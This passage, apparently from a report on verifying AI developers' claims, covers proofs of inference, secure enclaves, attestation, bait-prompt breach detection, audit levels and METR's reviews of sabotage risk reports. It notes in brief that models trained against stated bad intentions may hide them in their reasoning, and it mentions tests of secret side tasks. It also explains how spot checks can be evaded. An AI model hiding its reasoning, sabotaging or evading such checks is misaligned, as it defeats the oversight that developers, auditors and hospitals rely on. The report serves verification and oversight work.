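Three design choices account for much of the speed. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only about 17 billion of its weights, and the prover does work only for those. The prover also starts after the reply is finished. The model has to write its tokens one at a time, but the prover can then process them all together. Finally, the computer feeds the weights to the chip in sections, so one chip with 80 GB of memory is enough.

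The figure of 110 tokens a second applies to batches. In Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the speed is 17.41 tokens a second for a single request and 111.23 for 24 requests proved together, which takes nearly four minutes. A customer could therefore get an answer at once and the proof some minutes later. That delay would be fine when the hospital is auditing a service, but too long for a doctor who needs to act on the answer immediately.

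By these figures, verifiable test scores are practical. A thousand questions of about a thousand tokens each would take one H100 around two and a half hours to prove. The proofs would total nearly 19 GB, and checking them would take about 15 minutes if 24 threads could each work on a different proof at full speed. Proving everything a popular service produces would be much less practical, since the developer would need some 70 to 95 chips making proofs for every chip answering customers.

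*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report that predates FlashProve, called real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". FlashProve has reached part of that goal. It can prove tokens faster than most people read them, but with a delay and only for short exchanges.

#### The proofs about the proof system

Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped build FlashProve, and a mistake in FlashProve's design could let a false proof through. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the team used machine-checked proofs partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

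FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. It agreed with the Lean program on every test proof, but that is weaker evidence than a theorem, so someone with a lot at stake might run the Lean program instead.

Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read the definitions to check that they describe the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to run tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, but it supplies a visual tool to help people compare them.

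No one has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. This is a bigger risk for the developer than for the hospital. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but a bug in how it handles its random masks might make the proofs leak the weights they are supposed to hide.

#### Limits

Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which would rule out most patients' full records. Song lists further limits. The number of layers and other features of the model's design are public. The model must either always choose the most likely next token or use a fixed random seed, so that the verifier can tell which token was correct. The team also hasn't yet formalised the zero-knowledge guarantee for batching, which FlashProve uses to reach its best speed.

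Song's most important objection is that FlashProve proves things about a whole-number version of the model, while commercial services run one that uses rounded decimals. The two versions usually agree. But when two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and every later token may then differ. An honest developer could not prove such a reply. If the developer gave no proof in those cases, each refusal would reveal something about the model's hidden calculations. The developer could avoid both problems by serving the whole-number version to customers, but would lose some of the speed that modern chips offer.

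### Comparisons with other systems

Speeds reported for different proof systems usually refer to different models on different machines, and Xia and colleagues warn that the figures in their own table aren't directly comparable. The closest to a direct comparison is between two systems that ran the same model, Maverick. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for that many tokens in a batch, or about a minute for a single request. It is therefore roughly 5,700 times faster in a batch and 900 times faster for a single request, though some of the gap may come from hardware.

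| System | Model | What was proved | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, or 2.6 tokens a second | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One pass over about 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds, or 1.5 tokens a second | CPU server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | A whole generated sequence | Up to 2.9 tokens a second | CPU server |
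| FlashProve | Maverick, 17 billion parameters active per token | Up to 1,024 tokens | 17 tokens a second, or 111 in batches | One H100 GPU |

zkLLM and FlashProve both ran on GPUs with models of similar active size. Multiplying tokens per second by active parameters gives a rough measure of how much computation each system proves per second. By that measure, FlashProve proves about nine times as much as zkLLM on a single request and more than fifty times as much in batches. FlashProve's better method explains only part of this difference, because it used the H100, a newer chip than the A100 that zkLLM used.

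The other two rows are closer to each other. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a single pass through GPT-2, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved sequences that a version of GPT-2 generated. DeepProve is up to about twice as fast per token, though it ran on a different server. It also proves a generated sequence all at once, so it doesn't have to prove the growing text again for each new token.

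In a blog post that Xia and colleagues cite, the company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for single requests to Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, also on one H100. That would be about three times FlashProve's speed for single requests, on a model with more active parameters. Attestable's proofs are also smaller, at 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

Some published comparisons are accurate but misleading. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) compares its method's speed with the 58.8 seconds FlashProve takes to prove "a single next token" after a 1,024-token prompt. FlashProve proves 17.41 tokens a second, so 58.8 seconds is the time it takes to prove 1,024 tokens. Most of that time is spent on the prompt, and proving a longer answer to a shorter prompt would take about as long with the same total number of tokens.

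### Cheaper checks

A developer can avoid most of the computation by proving only some of its replies. Suppose the hospital receives the replies and then picks 1% of them at random to be proved. Since the developer can't know which ones the hospital will pick, it has to be ready to prove them all. If it used the wrong model for 300 replies, there would be about a 95% chance that the hospital would pick at least one of them. At FlashProve's rates, proving 1% of replies would add roughly 70% to 95% to the GPU time of the service, which is still a lot but no longer unreasonable. This method is good at catching repeated substitutions, but a single substitution has a 99% chance of going undetected.

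Other methods check random parts of the computation behind each reply. According to Song, SLP proved 5 of the 163 blocks of computation in a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, in 1,259 seconds. This kind of check catches someone who swaps the whole model, because every block is then wrong, but it will usually miss a change to a single block. SLP also doesn't hide the data it uses.

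Song's FlashProve-Next is a more ambitious version of this idea. The service runs as usual, in rounded decimals, and records its intermediate values. Afterwards the prover commits to those records and proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation are correct to within the expected rounding error. This avoids FlashProve's problem with near-ties and also keeps system prompts and hidden reasoning private.

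FlashProve-Next needs 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups, because a developer making its own challenges by hashing can discard an unlucky attempt and try again. If half of the computation is bad, each sample has a one in two chance of missing it. Twenty samples would all miss it with a probability of about one in a million, which is too high when the developer can retry many times. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples, each attempt escapes detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the total chance over all the attempts is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion.

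That guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in a group is bad, or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Just under half can be bad in every reply without affecting whether the hospital accepts the proof. Song argues that real cheats are cruder, since swapping in a cheaper model makes everything wrong at once. In one trial with a small model, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included skipped layers and weights rounded to four bits. The hospital could lower the threshold to a tenth, but this takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

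With fewer samples, and with challenges from an outside source, FlashProve-Next took about 570 seconds in total to prove a reply that a model with 0.6 billion parameters had produced in 5.5 seconds. That is about 103 times as long, so its overhead is no better than FlashProve's, though the two figures come from very different set-ups. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies for now.

Checking takes far less computation when the weights are public. Merbaum and colleagues' system, also called Maverick, lets a client with a weak computer run a large model using a server it doesn't trust. The server does the matrix multiplications and the client does everything else. The client checks the server's results by combining them using random numbers and comparing the answer with one it can calculate quickly from public data prepared in advance. An error-correcting code spreads any mistake across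 many positions, so a few random checks will probably find it. The server does almost no extra work. A laptop that couldn't run Llama 4 itself received 7 to 15 checked tokens a second. The hospital could use this method with an open model, but not with the developer's secret one.

"Fingerprints" require even less data. TOPLOC records 258 bytes about the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and someone who has the model can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. The hospital can't do this for a closed model, but an auditor with access to the weights could.

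*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from systems that already hide the user's prompt from the server, and uses that secrecy to check the computation. One of its methods was about 15 times faster for a pass through Llama-2-7B than the best zero-knowledge proof available in February 2026, before FlashProve. The method resists many kinds of attack, but its guarantees are weaker than those of a zero-knowledge proof.

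### What the proofs assume

These proofs replace trust in the developer with assumptions about mathematics and software. Sumcheck on its own needs very few assumptions. If the challenges are truly random, even a developer with unlimited computing power could cheat only by getting a lucky one. The main assumptions come from the commitments and from using hashes as challenges. FlashProve relies on hash functions, so a developer that found a way to produce two sets of data with the same hash could change its weights after committing to them. zkLLM and zkGPT rely on elliptic curves instead, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Anthropic says that FlashProve's design should withstand such a computer.

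The security of hash-based proofs also depends on error-correcting codes. The prover encodes its data so that a lie affects many positions, and the verifier checks a few at random. For years designers relied on optimistic conjectures about how few checks would be enough. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) showed in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* that some of this optimism was misplaced. In an interview with them, the podcast zeroknowledge.fm describes the effect of recent results on conjectured security as slight.

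The usual remedy is to check more positions. In FlashProve-Next, if each check misses a lie with probability at most 9/16, then 100 checks miss it with probability about 2⁻⁸³. This falls short of Song's target of 2⁻¹⁰⁶ unless one accepts a more optimistic analysis. The design meets the target without that analysis when it uses 128 checks, and the extra checks made no noticeable difference to the proving time.

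In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. Proofs of inference don't rely on this hypothesis. They rely on particular hash functions being hard to attack in practice, and a method can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to be practical.

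One can write the search for two files with the same SHA-256 hash as a 3-SAT puzzle with roughly 100,000 variables or more. Even an algorithm that took only 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables would need about 2³¹⁶ steps to solve it. Trying files until two match takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is already far too many to be feasible. A practical algorithm for all such puzzles would break the security of these proofs, but the refutation doesn't provide one, and whether P equals NP is still open.

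Digg reported in November that Google DeepMind's agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old standard for encryption and signatures. FlashProve's proofs don't use RSA, but the hospital's other evidence might. If the auditor had signed its credential with a 1024-bit key, someone might be able to forge the signature and put a different model's commitment in the credential, and the proof of inference would then be valid for the wrong model.

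Anthropic and OpenAI have found other cryptographic weaknesses that they haven't made public. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said that they had restricted access to the findings and that these pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't fully check whether any of the weaknesses affect the hash functions that proofs of inference use, so the hospital has to trust the developers on this point.

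## Using secure hardware to attest what is running

A proof of inference would show the hospital which model wrote an answer, but the developer would still have to read the patient's notes to run the model. A secure enclave can address both problems. The hospital identifies the software before it sends anything, and the hardware prevents the provider's staff from reading the memory while the model runs.

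Enclaves also need much less computation than proofs. FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, whereas an enclave runs the model as usual and does a little extra work to encrypt data as it moves between chips. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that this overhead on an H100 was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for large models and long inputs. Some of them worked for Phala, which sells enclave-based inference, but another company's pricing also suggests that the overhead is small. The Canadian developer Cohere added enclaves to its Model Vault service in September 2026 at no extra charge, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

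An enclave can also answer immediately, process a patient's full record and use the ordinary rounded arithmetic that is difficult for proof systems to handle. Supporters therefore think attested hardware provides most of what a proof would with a small fraction of the computation. But the hospital has to trust a chip maker, and somebody has to know what the approved software does.

### Remote attestation, step by step

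Suppose the hospital is about to send a patient's record to the developer's machine.

**Measuring the software.** As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the chip combines each hash with a running value. If the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model have hashes *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the final value, called a measurement, is H(H(H(0, *h*₁), *h*₂), *h*₃). Changing any piece, or the order, changes the measurement. Software can add to the running value but can't restore an earlier one, so a tampered program can't hide that it loaded.

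**Signing the measurement.** The hospital sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The signing key stays inside the chip, and the chip's maker has issued a certificate for it.

The hospital's computer checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and makes sure that the maker hasn't revoked the key. It then checks whether the measurement matches a published value that it has approved.

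**Releasing the data.** If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the record with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

Without the random number, the developer could replay an accurate report from last month while running different software today. The report also needs the enclave's public key, because otherwise someone could pass along a report from a machine running the expected software and receive the record on a different one.

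How much the hospital learns from the comparison depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer releases its source code with exact build instructions, anyone can compile the program and see whether they get the same measurement. If it publishes only the value, the hospital learns that the software is the version the developer chose, but cannot tell whether that version secretly saves patients' notes.

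### Keeping users' data from the provider

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone on servers that use Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurement of every production release in an append-only public log and publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. A user's device refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. Apple could still write software that spies on people, but it would have to put that software where researchers might find it, which makes it hard to target one user in secret.

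Google's Private AI Compute, which followed in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips inside a similar sealed environment. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it for Google and concluded that the design protects strongly against rogue employees and outsiders, but not against a decision by Google as a whole. This limit is natural when one company designs the chips, writes the software and runs the data centre. Apple is in the same position, and its public log is valuable mainly because it makes such a decision harder to conceal.

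Cohere depends on other companies' hardware. Its Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment, pairs an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs running in a confidential mode. Intel also holds the approved measurements, so when a machine starts, Intel can confirm that it matches the configuration that Cohere, Intel and Nvidia agreed on. Cohere therefore can't alter the software without creating a mismatch with Intel's records, but a customer that relies on this check has to trust Intel for both the chip and the approved measurements.

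Cohere plans to release the source code of its serving software so auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. A Cohere director told Kerner that every response comes with an attestation report. Kerner still found it unclear whether the verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. A check at start-up would give the hospital little information about a machine that took over the work later in the day.

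Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI and Anthropic both published white papers on private inference, and that OpenAI then said in November that it was testing it.

### Keeping the weights from the customer

The hospital might prefer to run the model on its own computers so that patients' notes never leave the building. The developer would then have to hand over its weights, and so would face the copy problem.

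In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that specialises in enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft standard for this situation. "WCM protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Attestation works here as it does for users' data, except that the developer checks the customer's hardware before sending it the secret.

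The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software allowed to run them. It is signed by the developer and by a custodian, who operates the service that holds the decryption key. The hospital receives the weights in encrypted form. To load them, its enclave sends the custodian an attestation. If the measurement in the attestation is on the list, the custodian sends the key, encrypted so that only that enclave can use it. If a hospital technician has altered the serving program to save a copy of the weights, the measurement is different and the custodian does not send the key.

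Permission also expires. The enclave must renew it at set intervals or stop answering and erase its key. This lets the developer withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which it can't do once it has handed over an ordinary copy. But the hospital then depends on the custodian, and a long enough failure at the custodian's end could shut down a model that doctors are using.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes the public demonstration, in which a program releases a key if the measurement is approved and withholds it if the measurement has been modified. The evidence is synthetic, the key is a placeholder, and there are no weights or enclave. As Pogorelec points out, everything runs in one ordinary Python process. The demonstration therefore shows that the rules work as written, but gives no evidence about the hardware.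 The standard's 91 test cases have the same limit, and they skip the cryptographic check on the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers at two cloud companies, which would be better evidence if others could repeat it.

### Audits inside an enclave

The Attestable Audits design described earlier protects both the developer and the auditor. Because it hides the auditor's questions, the developer cannot train the model on them. Schnabl and colleagues showed that the design works by building a prototype and running standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, though a frontier model would need far more memory.

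The developer can't read the auditor's test code, so it needs the enclave's fixed software to release only the result. A score with one decimal place carries only about ten bits of information, which can't reveal much about billions of weights. A test program allowed to write long reports could copy the weights out piece by piece.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern models are too large for a single enclave's memory, and that training needs even more memory because it has to store much more than the weights. GPU enclaves have since made memory less of an obstacle to running a model, but it remains a serious one for training.

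The AFTUNE system keeps most of the work outside the enclave. The model runs at full speed on ordinary chips, while the provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers and sends the customer hashes of those values. Later the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave recomputes only those blocks and compares the results with the records, allowing for small rounding differences. The same method can check "fine-tuning", in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data.

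Like the spot checks on proofs, this easily exposes a swapped model but can miss a smaller change. If the provider tampered with one block in twenty, sixty audits of one block each would catch the tampering about 95% of the time. However, AFTUNE gives up an important advantage of enclaves, because the provider handles the prompts on ordinary machines and can read them.

### Promises of zero data retention

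Most customers have no attestation and rely on a promise of "zero data retention", meaning that the provider won't store prompts or answers after handling a request. Customers can often ask for this by setting a flag on each request. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published evidence that several providers had broken such promises.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing bait. Each prompt included a unique web link and unique login details for an empty account. Only someone who had read a prompt could open its link or try its login details. Dragos knew which provider had received each prompt and whether it carried a retention flag.

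The bait showed that intruders had been stealing data from three companies that host AI models, starting in mid-July in the earliest case. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), none of the three knew until Dragos told them, and some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag. Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) reports that Dragos had planted the bait among real customers' requests, which the intruders almost certainly copied too.

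Some prompts leaked without any break-in. On a marketplace where anyone can offer to run a model, some sellers attracted customers with the lowest prices and logged their prompts. An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched the secret links in about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked as not to be collected or retained. In one case, somebody posted a prompt's link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

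OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company said it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (particular models at particular providers), some only as a precaution. It also said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it would start running similar tests itself.

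The Chinese developer MiniMax replied two days later. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and opened some automatically, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax said it had deleted the stored links and switched the feature off where it had confirmed the problem. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Its explanation is plausible, since security software often inspects links. But customers who had asked for zero retention had no way to discover the feature beforehand, and they can't verify that it is now off.

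The table covers whether an enclave would have helped in these cases and in two others from the same period. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) mentions that the software company Notion disclosed a failure by its supplier Fireworks AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in at a company that already used enclaves.

| Incident | What happened | Would a properly checked enclave have helped? |
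|---|---|---|
| Three breached hosting companies | Intruders copied requests, some marked for zero retention | Probably, if only the enclave could decrypt the requests |
| Marketplace sellers | Sellers logged customers' prompts | Yes, if the approved software couldn't log them |
| MiniMax | A security system stored and opened links from prompts | Only if someone had checked the approved software for such a feature |
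| Fireworks AI | The company kept data despite a contract not to | Yes, if the approved software couldn't store data |
| NEAR AI | An intruder could have watched requests, including those in "confidential mode" | No, because the flaw was in software inside the enclave |

In the largest of the three breaches, the intruder obtained even requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the theft happened where traffic first reached the provider. Encryption that ended at that point would not have helped, so a hospital should encrypt its records all the way to the enclave.

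Bait can reveal that a provider broke its promise but can't show that the promise was kept, because a company that stores every prompt and never opens the links would pass the test. Attestation gives the hospital evidence in advance about what the machine can do with a record, as long as someone has examined the software.

### What approved software can still do

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that the software is good. Siddique writes that an attested program with an approved export function "still has that function". When NEAR AI was broken into, its enclave was running the software that the company had approved, but that software contained a flaw that let an outsider run code on the server. NEAR AI says it has fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

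Phala's case was different because the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller reports that Phala, which sells only enclave-based inference, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Miller argues that a properly used enclave would have stopped the theft. That is probably right, but for the protection to work, customers or their software must refuse to use a machine in the wrong mode.

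Outside reviewers have missed serious flaws in these services. Volunteers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's releases. In August they noticed that certain controls had no password, but they missed the two other flaws that made the break-in possible. Four volunteer reviews of another service, Venice, including one by Miller, overlooked a weakness that could have let an insider read encrypted answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no programme that pays people for reporting flaws in it.

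The checking software can be faulty too. Kang and colleagues examined six enclave-based systems for AI inference and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the check passed although the machine was running a different model from the one the user had approved. In others, nothing showed that the attested processor and the attested GPU had worked on the same request. The hospital could then receive a genuine chip's signature even though it was using the wrong model.

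Kang proposes proving mathematically what the approved software can and can't do. The proof is about the program, so engineers do it once and it adds no computation to each answer, unlike a zero-knowledge proof of inference. Bastion, one of the two prototypes, applies this approach to a small existing program that runs Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the program can't create, change or delete files and can send its output only through one private channel. It holds for any weights that fit the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

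The other prototype, Verity, also covers mistakes in how a program reuses memory when it serves many people. Such a mistake could let one patient's record affect the answer to another patient's question, even if the hardware works perfectly. Verity proves that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model. So far it does this for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The programs that serve large models are far bigger and change often, so it may be a long time before they can be proved correct in this way.

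### Chip makers and physical access

Even with perfect software, the hospital has to trust the company that made the chip. Someone who copied a key that the maker had certified could sign a report describing any software they liked. The verifier would see a valid signature and the expected measurement. Pogorelec stresses this limit in the Weight Custody Manifest, and it applies to every service that relies on attestation. The maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody notices the theft.

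Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses that depend on physical access to the machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports one from September that affects enclaves from both Intel and AMD. An attacker needs both control of the server and physical access to it. When other researchers reported physical attacks in 2025, Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand such attacks.

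That is a reasonable position for a chip that protects a bank's data from other customers of the same data centre. It is less reassuring here, because the party with physical access is often the one the enclave is supposed to keep out. A hospital that sends its notes to a developer's data centre wants protection from the developer, whose technicians can open the machines. Guards, cameras and sealed cases can make it hard for one dishonest employee to act alone, but they offer little protection if the company is dishonest.

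The problem is worse when the weights go to the customer, who then owns the machine and can work on it in private for months. A hospital has little reason to try this, but a company posing as a customer to steal a frontier model might think it worth the effort, and the developer could never get the weights back. A developer with very valuable weights may therefore prefer to keep the machine on its own premises and let the hospital check it remotely, but then the hospital has to worry about who can open the machine.

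## Auditors and regulators as trusted readers

Even if the hospital could be sure that nobody had opened the machine, it would know only which model was running on it, not whether the developer had looked hard for dosing errors or dismissed an engineer who found some. To find that out, someone has to read internal documents, talk to staff and judge whether the developer's reasoning is sound. Many people therefore think that a trusted outsider should see the full record in confidence and publish a conclusion. Investors already rely on accounting firms in this way, without seeing a company's books themselves.

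In 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and more than fifty co-authors wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for outsiders to weigh the evidence for and against them. Audits were only one of the ideas in its ten recommendations, which also covered secure hardware, privacy-preserving computation, and rewards for people who find flaws. On audits, the report proposed little more than a task force to study how to conduct and fund them. Brundage has since left OpenAI and founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

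### Four levels of assurance

AVERI's plan is much more ambitious than the 2020 report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't earn trust just by publishing more, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They want outsiders with secure access to those details to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their practices against laws and industry standards.

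They would have auditors examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the risk. The developer may be using a more dangerous model internally that the auditor never hears about. It may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. It may also change a filter or a standing instruction after the audit, which is probably the hospital's biggest worry. A new instruction could make the model worse at children's doses even though its weights still match the published hash.

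Since audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs):

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through its API, some internal documents, the company's written assurances | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
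| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
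| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, they track the company's computing power closely enough to rule out large secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. The cost estimates are rough, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

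The scale would make audits easier to compare. Without it, "independently audited" could mean three weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years of inspections.

### What METR has read and reported

The most detailed public examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the final version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), partly to practise for obligations it might later impose on itself.

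METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the unredacted text, Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier safety decision. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the result balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

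The redactions included details of how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR found them justified on balance. The only ones that affected METR's assessment concerned how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version now mentions that Anthropic shared this information.

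In a redaction review, a reviewer who has read the hidden passages can vouch for how much they matter, as METR could. The credentials described earlier offer no such assurance. The hospital can count a credential's unopened hashes, but it can't tell whether they hide anything important.

METR also found a mistake. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A signature on the first answer wouldn't have exposed the error, since Anthropic apparently believed its answer.

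Other checks were also limited. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of computing power.

METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Sato, one of the evaluators, later explained that METR had redacted some of the checklist's details and exact wording, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. The public therefore doesn't know exactly what assurances OpenAI gave.

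Such assurances are hard to replace with proofs. In the version it sent to Anthropic, METR asked the company to confirm that it knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. A developer can prove that a document exists, but it can't open a commitment to show that nobody on its staff knows anything worse. The best available substitute is a statement from a named company that will be embarrassed, or liable, if the statement is false.

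METR's later reviews were more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic redacted five passages of that report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR accepted the redactions, but thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately. In one answer, it disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a side task. The model had probably done worse than reported, which slightly reassured METR about the model but led METR to expect more uncaught errors elsewhere in the report.

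In a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had wrongly counted a missing survey response as negative. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to show that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had since appeared elsewhere, including in its own tests. Judging the evidence separately from the conclusion helps readers decide how far to rely on the company's next report.

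These reviews show that a reader with access can find errors and publish criticism. METR agreed with the developer's main conclusion in all three, so they don't show what would happen if it rejected one.

### Government testers and sealed tests

Governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release with the developers' permission. AISI argues that state evaluators have a particular advantage on national security because they can use information and expertise that private auditors lack. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, AISI published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

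Long relationships also help. Anthropic reports that the British institute and its American counterpart found more complicated weaknesses through repeated testing, sometimes with daily contact, than they would have in a single evaluation. But Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few collaborations with government institutes had tried sharing material such as internal documents or the model's written reasoning.

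Tests that produce a score can run in an enclave instead, as in the Attestable Audits design. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an enclave on an Nvidia H100 ran biology questions held by AISI on GPT-2, which stood in for Anthropic's own model. Both GPT-2 and the questions were already public, so the pilot tested the setup without risking any real secrets.

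The second attempt used real ones. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the arrangement to an exam the student hasn't seen in advance.

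The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the earlier worry about physical access applies. An enclave would suit the hospital's 1,000 medical questions very well, but it can't replace interviews, so it couldn't have uncovered Anthropic's mistake about training pressure.

### Disclosure by tiers in law

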